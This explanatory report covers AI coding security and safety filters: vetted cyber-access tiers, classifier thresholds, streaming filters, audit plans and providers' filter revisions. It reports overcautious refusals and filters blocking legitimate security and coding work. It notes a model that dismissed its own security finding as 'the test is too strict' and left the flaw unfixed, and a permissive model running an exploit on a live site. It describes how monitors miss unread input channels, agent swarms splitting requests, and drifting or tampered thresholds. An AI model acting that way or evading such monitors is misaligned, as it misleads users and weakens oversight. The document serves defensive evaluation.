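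It also helps to put the destructive step last and make it easier to undo. Ada's script should confirm that the upload is complete, then move the folder to the bin instead of deleting it.

### Whether the model can repair its own code

A tool can send a scanner's finding back to the model and ask for a correction. Even a general reminder helped when Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four models with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 16 percentage points each for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, and by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of code that worked barely changed. A scanner's finding is more specific than a reminder, so it should help more with the flaw it identifies, but it doesn't help with flaws the scanner missed.

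Invented packages are easier to fix because the tool can check the new name immediately. With retries and a second model as a fallback, the system in *Names Can Hurt* produced code without invented packages for 76% of 300 prompts, though that code could still have security flaws.

The model may also reject a correct finding. Security experts reviewed 120 failed attempts from the test by Wu and colleagues and found that Kimi-K3 sometimes used its own tests to find a security problem, then left it unfixed on the grounds that "the test is too strict".

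A repair can also remove the warning but not the whole problem. The model could fix the shell command in Ada's script by passing each value separately:

```python
subprocess.run(["tar", "-czf", archive, folder], check=True)
```

This version is better because the shell no longer interprets the names and, if the compression fails, `check=True` stops the script before it deletes anything. But a `name` that contains `../` could still put the archive outside `/tmp`, and `tar` may mistake a folder name that starts with a hyphen for an option. A scanner that looks only for shell commands would no longer flag this code, despite these problems.

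A tool should therefore accept a repair only after rerunning all the checks and the project's own tests, and preferably also an attack that worked against the old version. After two or three failed attempts, asking a person makes more sense than trying again. Another model might also help, since at least one of the six agents wrote working, secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. However, the tool would need a reliable test to pick out the secure version.

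### The same code for a defender and an attacker

When a software company publishes a fix for a security flaw, a defender may write an exploit to confirm that the fix works. An attacker can use the same exploit against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. No one can distinguish the two uses by analyzing the code. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authority.

Anthropic wants Claude Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, because this helps defenders more than attackers, but not flaws that only Fable could find. This limit therefore loosens as other companies' models improve.

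These filters also interfere with ordinary programming. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's safeguards rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, although every task asked only for working software. Helton describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how Claude Code blocked a request and pointed to an application form. Anthropic approved the application for dual-use work within a few days.

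Such applications are now central to how the big providers treat security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who uses them. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user's request for an exploit for a published flaw but wrote it for a verified user. GPT-5.5 refused when the verified user asked it to try the exploit on a live website, but a more permissive model for specially approved testers went ahead.

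OpenAI has since replaced those levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic has had three levels since October 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, assessing flaws, checking fixes |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
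| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login, at different access levels. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. Blue access removes the separate filters, but Sol's training still makes it refuse most of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

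Access also depends on the model. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on Astra, where only Red users get fewer refusals. OpenAI released its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026, at first to a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the limit to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

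Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says programmers don't need special access to review code or fix known flaws. Individuals who want Defense Access must show government-issued identification, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team applicants need evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports, and Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It generally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

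Verifying a user's identity does not show that the owner of the target system has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks some testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but a model usually has to rely on the user's claim that this happened. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained that model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help when an agent strays outside its assignment, but not when the user lies about what the assignment allows.

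Verified accounts are also valuable to thieves. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived access keys, even for Defense Access. Neither company lets members pass their access on to customers by default, because people the company hasn't verified would then be writing the requests.

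## Choosing a filter's threshold and finding what it misses

Vetted access helps only the users a provider has checked. For everyone else, the threshold largely determines how much harmful output a filter lets through and how much legitimate work it interrupts.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will miss five harmful requests a day. It will block 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

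The table compares this setting with a higher and a lower threshold, for which the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Extra wrong stops for each extra harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85 | 100 | – |
| Medium | 95 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Low | 99 | 10,000 | 2,250 |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low makes sense only if missing one harmful request is worse than interrupting 2,250 harmless ones, which depends on the subject. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. But few people would accept 2,250 interruptions to stop one more copy of a simple computer virus that antivirus software already catches.

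Wrong stops also differ in how much harm they do. A student can usually rephrase a question, but a defender who can't confirm a security flaw may leave it open to attackers. Sending blocked requests to a less capable model reduces the harm of a wrong stop, so a provider that does this can set a lower threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a downloadable filter for users' requests, recommends a separate threshold for each category of harm, set to catch more in high-risk categories and to raise fewer false alarms in categories with many legitimate uses.

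### What a second check changes

A slower, more accurate check can review whatever the first filter flags. Suppose it confirms 97% of the harmful requests it sees and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones.

| Design | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Requests sent to the slower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium threshold alone | 95 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Medium threshold, then second check | 92 | 20 | 1,095 |
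| Low threshold, then second check | 96 | 200 | 10,099 |

The last design catches slightly more harm than the single filter and wrongly stops a fifth as many requests, while only 1% of traffic waits for the slower check. The first threshold has to be low because the second check can't catch anything the first one missed. The 2% has to come from tests on flagged requests. The harmless requests among them are the ones that look most suspicious, so a check that does well on random traffic may do worse on them.

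*HaloGuard 1.0* suggests using a small filter, then a larger one for uncertain cases, then a human reviewer. If each review took three minutes, reviewing the 296 requests that the last design stopped would take about 15 hours a day.

### Setting the threshold from harmless examples

Developers usually set a threshold by scoring harmless examples and finding the score that only the intended share of them reaches. With 1,000 examples, a 1% target puts the threshold close to the tenth-highest score, while at 0.1% a single example would determine it. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) had only 71 harmless robot instructions for this purpose, so one or two of them determined each threshold.

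The method also needs scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a filter that reasons before it decides, and 99.8% of the filter's scores were almost exactly zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

A long session with a coding agent gives a filter many chances to raise a false alarm, so Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for whole sessions in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their filter reads the activations of Beam, a Reflection AI model. They allowed it to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions.

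The same threshold flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Changes in traffic can also raise the rate. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of harmless chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger jump for a filter based on text similarity. The filter raised no false alarms on 192 calibration examples from each of two models, but when the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.81% of one model's harmless replies and 35.94% of the other's. A provider should calibrate on recent traffic from its own product, since a published false positive rate may be several times too high or too low.

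### Stopping too early or too late

A streaming filter also has to choose when to stop an answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes two errors that a filter on finished answers cannot make. A streaming filter can stop an answer that looks suspicious at the start but would have stayed safe, or it can stop a harmful answer only after the user has seen some of the harmful text.

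HaloGuard 2.0 is a downloadable filter that reads the request and scores each token of the answer. It stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70. The first condition catches very short harmful answers, and the second catches answers that gradually become harmful with moderately high scores.

To test the timing, Lenin and colleagues define the onset of harm as the first character of the earliest passage that makes an answer unsafe. They made 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A filter handles a pair correctly if it stops the harmful answer and doesn't stop the safe one.

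The first version of the filter got only 13.9% of the pairs right, stopping the harmful answer but not the safe one. It stopped both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and it never stopped only the safe one. If it had been responding to the answers, it would probably have made that last mistake in a few pairs. Lenin and colleagues conclude that it was responding to the request, which is the same for both answers. On the harmful answers, it typically fired 40 tokens before the harm began.

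This happened because only 2.2% of the harmful answers in the training data began with anything safe, so the filter could score well using only the request. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the filter on 106,043 new answers, which included safe and unsafe answers to the same requests. About half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. They then averaged the copy's weights with the original's. Across six public tests, the average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 (out of 100), and wrong stops fell from 1,465 to 912.

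In an earlier round of training, the retrained copy alone scored 72.6% on detecting harm that began partway through an answer and had an F1 of 76.3. Averaging lowered the detection score to 47.6% but raised F1 to 81.0. F1 measures whether the filter eventually reaches the right verdict, so a company that shows text immediately might prefer the retrained copy alone.

HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly stopped 14.3% of the safe answers across the six tests and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. Those tests contain many difficult cases, but at that rate it would wrongly stop about 143,000 of the million daily requests. Even these results may somewhat overstate the filter's accuracy, because Lenin and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same tests and used the filter's errors on them to design the new training data. Choosing the thresholds on one half of each test and scoring the other half reduced F1 only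 to 83.3, but this doesn't correct for the training data having been designed around errors on those tests.

### Training on harmless examples near the boundary

Better training data can reduce both kinds of error, which changing the threshold can't do. HaloGuard 1.0's developers gave each narrow type of harmful request a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. For code, a request to delete a company's backups so that it has to pay a ransom might be paired with a request to delete backups older than 30 days. A filter that relies only on the words "delete" and "backups" would get one of them wrong.

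Nearly half of HaloGuard 1.0's training examples (47.9%) are harmless requests close to a boundary. Another 17.2% are everyday requests, which address a different error, where the filter flags a request because of an innocent use of a word or unusual formatting. In English tests, the smaller version of the filter flagged 4.3% of safe requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

The harmful half of each pair matters too. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the filter's false positive rate, but the share of harmful answers it caught fell by 17 percentage points because it had started to treat whole topics as safe.

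### Who gets stopped by mistake

Wrong stops affect some users more than others. At the same threshold, Alfano and colleagues' filter flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. Suppose a filter wrongly stops 1,000 of a million daily requests, an overall rate of only 0.1%. If security workers send 1% of the requests and the filter wrongly stops 5% of theirs, they account for 500 of the 1,000 wrong stops.

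Models' own refusals show a similar pattern. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an authorised cyber defence competition. Three models refused 12.2% of them overall, ranging from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one designed with a focus on safety. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. These refusals came from the models rather than separate filters, but a filter that relies on vocabulary would stop the same people.

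A general test of over-blocking may not show how often a filter blocks legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that a low rate of false blocking on one test did not carry over to a set of 70 such requests. Even the filters used as a reference blocked 9 to 18 of them.

### Languages, formats and subjects missing from training

HaloGuard 1.0 was trained on 46 languages, with fewer harmful examples in some than in others. On a test in 17 languages, its smaller version wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe requests in Hindi and 62.7% in Thai, compared with 22.1% in English. An early version had learned from translations of harmful requests only, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Adding harmless translations reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 misses more harmful answers in Hindi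 (22.2%) than in English (4.6%).

Some filters cannot read certain input formats. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) sent 300 inputs, 100 of them harmful, through a channel that two text-only filters do not read, and neither filter blocked any. A test with only harmless inputs would have shown a false positive rate of 0% without revealing that the filters missed every harmful input.

Filters may recognise harm in a new subject only if they also flag many harmless requests. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* tested chat filters on instructions to a robot that implied harm without stating it. Even with thresholds loose enough to flag 9.9% of harmless instructions, the robot completed the harmful task unflagged in 13% to 62% of trials, depending on the filter. Even within cybersecurity, the form of a request affects whether a filter catches it. Alfano and colleagues trained their filter on long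 sessions with coding agents, and it caught 78.7% of harmful requests sent on their own.

### How Anthropic revised Fable 5's filters

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters after users complained. When it launched the model in June 2026, Anthropic said it was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected false positives to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

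Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity filter before later loosening it. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model offline for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

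In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's policy to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but its announcement gives no detection rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a better filter rather than from accepting more risk.

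Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, partly because the policy now allows users to look for software flaws. That part of the drop shouldn't count as better accuracy. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the change as answering a major criticism from developers. The founder of a company that routes requests between models said the interventions were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude.

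Complaints also led Anthropic to reveal a safeguard. Fable 5 had launched with hidden restrictions on work to develop advanced language models, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within days, Anthropic apologised and made the restrictions visible, and it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the restrictions were originally hidden because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower. But users can't report a mistake if they don't know that a filter intervened, so it is much harder to find cases where a hidden filter wrongly blocked something.

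### What no threshold can fix

Some harm can't be detected from any single request. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) studies groups of up to 10,000 software agents that together map a target's systems. Each agent sends only three requests and looks harmless on its own. The detector scores the combined stream of requests, with a threshold based on the highest score in each of 299 harmless streams. A provider can do something similar only if it keeps records and can tell which requests belong together, and it still can't see requests sent to other companies' models.

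A filter also cannot determine why someone wants a program. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how much the answer would help an attack, and how serious the attack could be, against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. Technical difficulty counts on both sides of this comparison. This is a sensible basis for a policy, but it relies on who typically sends a request, so it will sometimes be wrong about the person who actually sent it.

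A filter covers only the model it is attached to. Anthropic examined the one working exploit in Amazon's report and found that every model it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Blocking such a task on Fable 5 inconveniences its users but barely limits attackers.

### A plan for testing a filter

An audit should measure both kinds of error and the timing of stops on material that was not used to train the filter or choose its threshold.

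1. **Set the targets first.** Decide whether to count requests, answers or whole sessions, and choose acceptable error rates for each subject.
2. **Hold back whole families of attacks.** If variants of one attack appear in both training and testing, the result will look too good. The test also has to be large. Catching 95 attacks out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%, while 950 out of 1,000 narrows the range to about 93% to 96%.
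3. **Sample ordinary traffic.** Take recent requests at random, with separate samples for security work, long agent sessions and each major language. About 3,000 harmless examples without a false alarm are needed to show that the rate is probably below 0.1%.
4. **Test the timing.** Use pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request, with the onset marked. Count the safe answers that the filter stops and the harmful tokens that it lets through.
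5. **Search for misses where they are likely.** In the opening example, five harmful requests are hidden among about 999,000 that the filter allowed. A random sample of 10,000 would contain one only about 5% of the time. Reviewers will find more by reading requests that scored just below the threshold and following up reports of abuse.
6. **Check the labels.** HaloGuard 1.0's developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors and decided that the test itself was wrong in 77% of the supposed misses, but in only 3% of the false alarms. They judged by their own policy, so an independent reviewer might disagree.
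7. **Repeat the tests** on a fixed schedule and after any change to the model, the filter or the policy. HaloGuard's developers run a weekly cycle, with four days of attacks by outside testers and three days of retraining on the successful ones.

Model updates are especially risky for filters that read activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the filter. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Eight of the ten increases were in a group that mostly compared raw models with versions trained to follow instructions, a bigger change than most product updates.

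AUROC, a common accuracy check that measures how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, would not have revealed any of this, because it never changed by more than 0.006. In the case where false alarms fell, users would have noticed only fewer interruptions, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

To correct the false-alarm rate, the provider keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them again with the new model and resets the threshold. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of the first group. The provider has to protect the set from tampering, because when Shire and Kim simulated tampering with 1% of it, the reset filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold also doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the filter still catches, so the provider has to run the held-out attacks again before releasing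 the update.
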